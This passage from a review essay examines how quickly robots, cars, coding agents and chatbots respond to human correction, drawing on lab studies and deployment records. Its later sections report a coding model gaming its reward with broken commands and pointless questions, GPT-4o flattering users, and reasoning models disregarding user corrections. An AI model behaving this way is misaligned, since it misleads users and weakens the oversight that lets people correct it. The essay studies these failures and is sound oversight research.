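$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

With $H = 50$, $s = 25$ and $d = 6$, the first six commands, which cover 0.12 seconds, are fixed. The pull is 0.88 on the seventh command, falls to 0.19 by the sixteenth, and is zero for the last 25.

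Black and colleagues tested the method on six tasks for a two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts, over 480 episodes and 28 hours of robot time. The model took 97 milliseconds to produce each chunk, and the network added 10 to 20 milliseconds. An extra artificial delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds did not slow the robot's progress, whereas the method with pauses got steadily slower as the delay increased. Methods that averaged successive chunks made the robot shake so much at these delays that its protective stop triggered.

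None of the tasks changed partway through, so these results cover delay but not correction. An owner who says "Not over the laptop" wants an abrupt change of plan, which the pull towards the old chunk discourages. A designer could switch off the pull after a correction and keep only the first $d$ commands, which the robot can't avoid executing.

Some newer systems commit the robot to less motion at a time. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that people talk to, describes a controller called MIRA that releases only a short stretch of motion, after checking it for collisions, so it can still revise the rest if someone interrupts. The robot in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also executes only the first part of each chunk of actions, and its vision-language-action model has a separate branch for corrections that stays inactive during normal operation.

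*πR²* (2026) presents a model that updates joint positions at every control step and images and language less often, because joint positions are much faster to process. This should help the robot respond faster to a push, but not to a spoken objection.

### Preferences kept in the prompt

A correction to one movement may also be relevant to the next task. To reuse it, a system has to store it, but retraining a large model after every remark would be far too slow. *In-context learning* avoids retraining because the model adapts to notes or examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

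Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, used this for household tasks such as tidying a table. Their method, In-Context Learning from Human Feedback, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task, the positions of the objects and any stored preferences, then decides which objects should go on, in or near which others.
2. A separate program finds exact positions and reports problems such as collisions, which the language model uses to revise its plan.
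3. The person gives an instruction or simply moves things afterwards.
4. The language model summarises what the person seems to want in a sentence, such as a preference for laying things flat instead of stacking them, and adds it to the prompt.
5. When the prompt is nearly full, the model condenses the stored preferences into more general ones.

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared their method with a version whose prompt omitted the material on learning preferences. With plain boxes and cylinders, including that material raised the similarity between the inferred and true preferences from 0.47 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. It also raised the score for applying the preference to new scenes from 67 to 85. With everyday objects, that score rose only from 89 to 93, perhaps because the model could already predict how people arrange such things. The tests with plain and everyday objects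 used different preferences, so their results are only roughly comparable.

Stored sentences take effect the next time the model runs, and an owner can read them and delete a wrong one. But condensing them can erase an important exception, and the language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) produced more illogical plans as the number of objects grew. The method also learns only preferences about outcomes, such as where a cup should end up, and not how the robot should carry it there. Finding exact positions took an average of 0.6 seconds, on top of the time for the language model.

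### Games that do not wait

Most tests of language models pause the task while the model thinks. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running while the model thinks in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food, and Overcooked. They measured time in *tokens*, the word fragments that a model generates, so that the results wouldn't depend on hardware. Each game advances after a fixed number of tokens, and if the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game uses a default move.

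An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per move. Its score fell to 0.05 with 4,000 tokens because its plans were out of date. In one game, it planned a sensible route from a position the snake had already left, and the route led the snake into a wall. An agent that had to answer within each move kept up, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. AgileThinker, which runs a fast and a slow model together and lets the fast one read the slow one's unfinished reasoning, still scored 0.58 at 4,000 tokens per move.

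Wen and colleagues repeated the test using wall-clock time, but the pace was still very slow. Each move lasted six minutes, the time their models needed to generate about 8,000 tokens.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, used much shorter intervals of 50 to 400 tokens. These intervals would last about 2 to 19 seconds at the speed Wen and colleagues measured, but the model here had only 4 billion parameters and probably ran faster. They argue that an agent should learn under time pressure instead of having a fast component added afterwards. They made three changes to the model's training and measured the effect of adding each in turn. The table gives the rewards in Snake.

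| Training | 200 tokens per move | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | 50 tokens, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| New observations also arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Time limit also tightens gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Giving the model new observations while it reasoned helped most when it had time to use them. At higher speeds, gradually lowering the token limit made more difference. Training began with a limit of 1,600 tokens and cut it by about 20% every 40 steps until it reached 50. On an unfamiliar task at the highest speed, though, the complete method was only slightly better than simply training in a game that kept moving.

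AgileThinker, which pairs a slow model with a fast one, averaged only 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks in this study. It started from a model that had trained in games that waited for each move, which suggests that the pairing doesn't make up for a lack of practice under time pressure.

### New instructions in the middle of reasoning

In these games, the situation changes but the goal stays the same. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested what happens when the instructions change. They recorded a model's reasoning on a mathematics or programming problem, cut it off between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. Some of the programming problems came from a set on which one of the models spends over six minutes per problem on average, so a user might well want to step in.

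Some messages told the model to stop reasoning and answer. Accuracy was generally higher when these messages came later, but after an early one the models often kept reasoning inside the answer. On hard problems, this made some answers up to ten times as long as usual. A system that relied on such a message to meet a deadline could miss the deadline while appearing to comply.

Other messages asked the models to hurry, which did little harm on easy problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones. The models sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call *panic*.

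The remaining messages corrected the problem statement, for instance by changing the lowest score a jury can give from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model's reasoning included doubts about the correction, and its answer did not take the correction into account, even though its instructions told it to expect updates. Models differed in how often they did this, and GPT-OSS rarely did.

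Wu and colleagues reduced such errors by adding a sentence, in the model's own voice, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the easier mathematics tests but not on the hardest ones or on programming. Because the sentence doesn't verify anything, it would presumably make a model just as ready to accept a mistaken or malicious correction.

Models usually needed less computation to continue after a correction than to start again, which is a reason to make them handle interruption well. The main tests used models whose weights anyone can download, because commercial providers don't let outsiders intervene while a model is reasoning. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the strongest commercial models.

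### A latency budget for "Not over the laptop"

Suppose the robot carrying the mug combines the fastest published parts. Nobody has measured this combination, so the total delay is an estimate. The owner takes one second to notice the problem, as in the earlier mug example, and another to say "Not over the laptop". The estimate assumes that transcribing the words takes half a second and interpreting them takes 1.07 seconds, the time Liu and colleagues' game agent needed to choose its first move. The motion figures come from Black and colleagues' robot, assuming it starts a new chunk every 25 commands, or half a second.

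| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 1.0 |
| Speaking | 1.0 |
| Transcribing the words | 0.5 |
| Choosing a new goal | 1.07 |
| Waiting to start the next chunk | 0 to 0.5 |
| Computing and sending the new motion | 0.12 |
| **Total** | **3.7 to 4.2** |

The robot would pass over the laptop in two seconds, so its response would come about two seconds too late. The total response time would be about seven seconds with Liu and colleagues' larger model alone, and over half a minute with the 30-second assembly system. Computing the motion takes only about 3% of the total, so a faster VLA would barely reduce the delay.

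Removing steps between speech and motion would help more. *Late Breaking Results* (2026) describes a VLA that processes speech without transcribing it and responds three times as fast as a system that transcribes first. Even if every stage after the owner stops speaking were three times as fast, the total would still be at least 2.6 seconds. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes methods that use a spoken or written correction to adjust the robot's path or safety limits without going back to a high-level plan.

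A robot can also start to respond before the sentence ends. In *Premover* (2026), the robot begins to move once it has heard enough of an instruction to determine where to start. The method assumes that the task won't change as the person speaks, so it can't yet handle "Put it on the desk, no, the shelf". For corrections, slowing down or stopping is probably a more useful early response. A robot that paused when it heard its owner object could react soon after the first word, perhaps 1.3 seconds after the problem became visible, and then take as long as it needed to interpret the rest. It would sometimes stop for a remark meant for someone else, but with coffee above a laptop, an unnecessary stop is a minor mistake.

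### What simulated partners leave out

Wen and colleagues' cooking partner follows a script, delivering onions to a pot or a counter. Wu and colleagues' corrections are clear and accurate, and each arrives once, at a point the researchers chose. Real users mumble, repeat themselves, object to the wrong thing, or notice too late to say anything. Tests with simulated users can measure how a model handles a given message, but not whether a person would have sent it in time. Records of deployed systems give better evidence of how often people interrupt.

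People also adapt to the machine. An owner whose robot does not respond to two spoken corrections may grab its arm instead, or stop using the robot. A scripted partner does neither, so testing with one can make a slow system look more usable than it is.

The studies with human players avoid some of these problems, but the players all wanted a high score, so the agents had no individual values to learn. But the score didn't capture everything the players cared about. On one of Zhang and colleagues' two maps, players preferred the version of DPT-Agent that didn't try to infer their habits, although they scored nine points less with it on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest players may have liked this version because it did slightly more of the work.

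## Evidence from deployed vehicles, coding agents and chatbots

Companies that run driverless taxis, coding agents and chatbots have records of how often real users interrupt a machine and what happens when nobody is free to answer its questions. These companies decide what to publish, often while selling or defending the product, so their figures warrant some caution.

### Driverless cars that ask for advice

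In the laboratory experiments, a person noticed that a robot was going wrong and corrected it. Waymo's robotaxis instead start the exchange themselves. They drive autonomously and contact remote staff when they encounter an ambiguous situation. For example, if traffic cones are arranged in an unusual pattern, a car might send staff a question about which lane is closed (Waymo, 2024). A staff member answers or suggests a path, and the car's software determines whether to follow the advice.

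The staff don't watch the cars between requests, so they can't help with an error unless the software detects its own uncertainty and sends a request.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a centre in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. About 70 staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds" without giving a number. A typical round trip takes half a second at most, so the rest of the wait is presumably a person looking at the scene and choosing an answer.

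Waymo also told Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests for help themselves before anyone answers. It withheld the number of requests as a trade secret, so outsiders can't check this claim or work out how often a car needs help. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

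Markey's office was also concerned that average one-way latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies. It cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But that research is about steering a car remotely, and most of these companies only let their staff give advice. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. When an answer takes several seconds, an extra tenth of a second makes little difference, provided the car can keep itself safe in the meantime. Aurora explicitly requires this of its driverless trucks, which should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers.

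Wrong advice from a remote worker can be worse than late advice. The companies all maintain that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but US crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Markey's office suggests that latency may have contributed, but offers no evidence. The case shows that a car's ability to reject bad advice depends on how well it interprets the scene itself, and this car had requested help because it was uncertain about the scene.

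### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state.

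Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and began parking or recalling the cars faster. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

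Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. These stops total at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

These figures come from the fleet's records, but they don't show how many stops the backlog caused. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour, and it doesn't report how many involved an unanswered request. Its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), emphasised that the cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Not every stop happened at a dark signal, so dividing the stops by the crossings wouldn't give a failure rate.

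Waymo introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment and acknowledged that it needed to refine the rule to match its current scale. To see why scale matters, suppose 70 staff serve only these 829 cars and take ten seconds per answer, so they can answer seven questions a second in total. If each car asks once every ten minutes, about 1.4 questions arrive per second and hardly any car waits. If all the cars ask at once, the last one waits about two minutes, even with the same network speed. Average latency on an ordinary day is therefore a poor predictor of the delay when many machines become uncertain for the same reason.

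Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in the cars' questions about dark traffic signals. Staff can also now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to ask less often. This second change looks especially sensible because one piece of human feedback can replace hundreds of identical answers. But the filing reports no test of either change in a later power cut.

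People outside Waymo had the most urgent corrections to make. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that an ambulance lost 40 minutes. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure apparently counts stops rather than individual cars.

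Stopping does little harm when a household robot is unsure where to carry a mug. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, and hundreds of them can slow traffic across a city, so a fallback that is safe for one machine may be harmful when a whole fleet uses it at once.

Much of this information became public only because officials kept asking. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed the number of stops was confidential, then disclosed it voluntarily three weeks later. At another hearing in March, it declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. It also wouldn't give the ratio of remote staff to operating cars, although it had published worldwide totals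 for both two weeks earlier.

### Ten seconds for a driver to take over

In privately owned cars with automated driving, the person who has to help is normally in the driver's seat. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver watching the road. When such a system reaches its limits, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take control. The system must keep driving in the meantime and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system must wait until at least ten seconds after the demand began before slowing the car to a stop, unless there is a severe fault.

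Ten seconds is well above the laboratory average of 2.72, but some drivers need longer, so the regulation relies on the car to stop itself if necessary.

A car can use such a system at up to 130 km/h, a speed at which it covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Something may well appear in the road within that distance, so the regulation also requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. In effect, the system makes every decision needed within a few seconds, leaving the driver only those that can wait. The ten seconds are a legal minimum, however, and don't show how often drivers on public roads respond in that time.

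### How often users interrupt a coding agent

Programmers who work with an AI agent usually have more time. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, and most mistakes are reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. A turn began when the agent started work and ended when it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the beginning of October, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes; by January, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

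New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving individual actions more often, in over 40% of sessions by the time they had completed 750, compared with roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50.

Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. This is plausible, but the company acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some users may have changed the default setting, which required approval of every action, just because they disliked it. People who found the agent unhelpful may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. The study records when people interrupted the agent, but not how many mistakes they missed.

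The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew with the complexity of the task. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
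|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
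| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 5% of the interruptions happened because the user wanted something different. Many of the others concerned facts that the agent lacked, which suggests that an agent could avoid many interruptions by gathering more information about the project beforehand. People's wishes may have changed more often than the 5% figure suggests, because someone whose agent will finish in 45 seconds can wait and ask for something different in the next message.

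Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so they relied on Claude's classifications, which they checked against internal data where they could. The sample also comes from one company's product and covers work whose results people can test. Running a program to see whether it works is much easier for a user than judging legal or medical advice.

### Approval without attention

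Frequent review protects people only if they look at what they are approving. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Most of the individual actions were probably harmless, so even careful users would be expected to approve most of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

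The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers with a real database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. The decline over the session is therefore probably more informative than the absolute rates. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, shorter review intervals are always at least as safe as longer ones, but here, asking people to review every action seems to have made each review less useful.

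The company published these results to support its commercial decision to make automated checking the default. Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% with automated checks. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and a model graded the harm.

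Automated checking can recognise a command that would delete a production database, but it has less information for determining which of two harmless designs a programmer prefers. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people use their limited attention better when reviewing plans, because one decision there settles many later actions.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

Even when an agent works without interruption, programmers normally check its code before adding it to a shared project. They do this through a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can discuss, approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests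 per engineer within a year.

Output per active developer at one company rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they adopted AI tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over that period. They attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused.

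The number of people reviewing the work grew much more slowly than the work itself.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

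Human effort increased even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 at the end. The number that people commented on rose from 39 to roughly 65, while the number without any written human comment rose from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approving about twice as many without comment. Useful feedback grew roughly in line with the number of people available to give it, but the machines' output grew twice as fast.

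Code review has less strict deadlines than controlling a robot arm, so a shortage of reviewers could lengthen queues, and to some extent it did. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from their first human review to being merged than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. But the company mostly kept pace by using automated review and, late in the period, approving some changes automatically.

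The study found no sign that quality suddenly fell. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The study cautions that these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Reversals are especially hard to interpret because people have to notice a problem before they reverse a change, and they were examining a smaller share of the code.

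This evidence is more independent than most company reports because the company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing. However, it comes from a single firm with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the changes in review are trends over time that other events at the company may also have affected.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and this share stayed steady. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive accounts caused it. Among contributors the paper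 calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. People who use AI occasionally may still get their work reviewed as before, while those who automate the most may produce more than their reviewers can check.

### Retraining a model on its users

A company with many users can also learn from what they do with a model's output, without asking them for comments. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, does this with two of its models. One of them, Tab, suggests code as a programmer types, and training makes it more likely to produce suggestions that programmers accept. If $J$ is the average reward, the basic method changes the model's parameters $\omega$ in the direction

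$$\nabla_\omega J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\omega}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\omega \log \pi_\omega(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_\omega(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model makes suggestion $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward for it. In words, the model becomes more likely to repeat suggestions that earned a reward.

The average has to be over suggestions from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new data on how people respond to it. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. For Composer, a model that carries out longer tasks, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions in each cycle, converts them into rewards and produces a new version every five hours. The company prefers real users to simulated ones because a simulation always misrepresents people to some extent.

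The measured gains were small. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The changes in users' behaviour don't establish that the model served them better, since people may keep code because they haven't noticed what is wrong with it.

According to the same summary, the model also learnt to exploit the reward. It sometimes issued broken commands to avoid a negative score, and it put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions. Suppose that an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 point if the user rejects it. An edit with a 30% chance of being kept is then worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points on average. If a question earns 0 points, the model scores better by asking one, even if the answer wouldn't help.

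Anthropic found that its agent asks more questions on harder tasks. It takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, though it concedes that some of the questions may be unnecessary. Cursor's experience complicates this interpretation because it shows that a model can learn to ask questions for reasons unrelated to what the user wants. A count of questions includes both kinds, so a better measure would be how often the user's answer changed what the agent did.

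Cursor calls its method real-time reinforcement learning, but its five-hour update cycle is far too slow to help with the task that produced the feedback, so the method is in effect frequent offline alignment. It also trains one model on all users' behaviour, so a programmer with unusual preferences has little influence on it. Because Cursor can release nearly five versions a day, testers have only a few hours to examine each one before the next replaces it.

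### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI learned from this how badly short-term approval can mislead training. It described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

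The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

Before release, some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

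The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced some of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. Changing the text that the model reads was the fastest remedy available, as with the household robots that store preferences in a prompt, even though the fault lay in the model's training.

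Four days is quick for a product of this size, but people had been acting on the model's advice throughout. More frequent updates might not have helped. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may sincerely like it at that moment, much as Carroll and colleagues' Bob does when he asks for more conspiracy content. If OpenAI had retrained the model on the same ratings every five hours, the model would probably have become even more flattering before anyone stepped in.
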